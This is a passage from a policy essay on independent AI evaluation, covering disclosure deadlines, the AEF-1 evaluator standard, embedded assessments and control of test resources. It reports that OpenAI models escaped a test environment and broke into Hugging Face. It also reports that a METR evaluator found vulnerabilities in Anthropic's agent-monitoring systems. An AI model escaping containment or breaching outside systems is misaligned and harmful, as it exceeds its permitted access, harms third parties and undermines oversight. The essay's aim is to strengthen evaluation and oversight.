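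The plan also serves the researcher poorly because it sets no deadline for the government to answer her. A government with power to authorise disclosure might delay a report that embarrassed it, or one about a jailbreak that the NSA wanted to use. A fixed limit, like the 30 business days in Europe's Code of Practice, would give officials time to check the flaw while stopping them from delaying disclosure indefinitely.

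### AEF-1 and the conduct of evaluators

CNAS's process is for assessing flaws, whereas the AEF-1 standard sets conditions for the people who look for them. It was released by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, groups its own practices under five headings from the standard: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and protection of sensitive information.

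SecureBio discloses whether a developer has funded an assessment, and never accepts funding that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove an unfavourable result. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on questions others have seen.

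A regulator should trust an unreplicated result more if the evaluator follows the AEF-1 standard. Its rule on redactions is especially useful because an official can see whether the missing pages matter without reading them. But evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and a group can follow every rule and still use a bad test. Someone independent would have to check compliance before a regulator could rely on an evaluator's claim to follow the standard.

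AEF-1 would also make a poor entry requirement because it calls for enough computing power and time for thorough testing. A student with one account may not have these, but the 6 leaks she found in 20 tests would be just as real. Regulators could use the standard to decide how much checking a report needs, and still accept reports from people who don't meet it.

### Evaluators inside the company

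An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

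An outsider with only a customer account could not have done either job. But at OpenAI the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Nor can one person working on site for three weeks show that a company is safe. Regulators should therefore give more weight to what the evaluators saw than to what they failed to find.

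Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information and would have to publish its response. Serious problems would go to the board, and then to a government body if they remained unresolved. The authors expect the government route to develop as the practice matures, but it would be better to agree on it at the start, so that an evaluator who discovers that managers are ignoring a dangerous flaw does not have to negotiate permission to report it.

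The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. A regulator should ask whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad report. Evaluators who stay a long time may also come to see problems as their hosts do, so rotating them would help.

### Who controls the test

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish between designing a test and controlling the computers, data, money and model access it needs. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes.

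African teams that designed a test without controlling the resources never had more than partial independence. Only two projects had high independence, and both controlled their own resources for as long as they had funding. One of them relied mainly on university hardware and volunteers, so independence need not be expensive, though working this way may limit the size of a study. The study acknowledges that this pattern is partly true by definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for firm conclusions.

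In a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes ran them and used their own scoring system. A report that names ten institutes may therefore represent far fewer than ten independent tests. A regulator should ask who ran the model, who scored the answers and who could have stopped publication. If the answer to all three is the same organisation, the report is closer to one finding than to several.

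Control of the scoring can also hide flaws. The automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If it found no dangerous answers in Kiswahili, the model might have been safe, or the software might have failed to recognise them. Adan and colleagues want partner institutes to have direct access to the models and to lead part of each exercise. Until that happens, a regulator in Nairobi has good reason to give a careful local report more weight than a reassuring international average.
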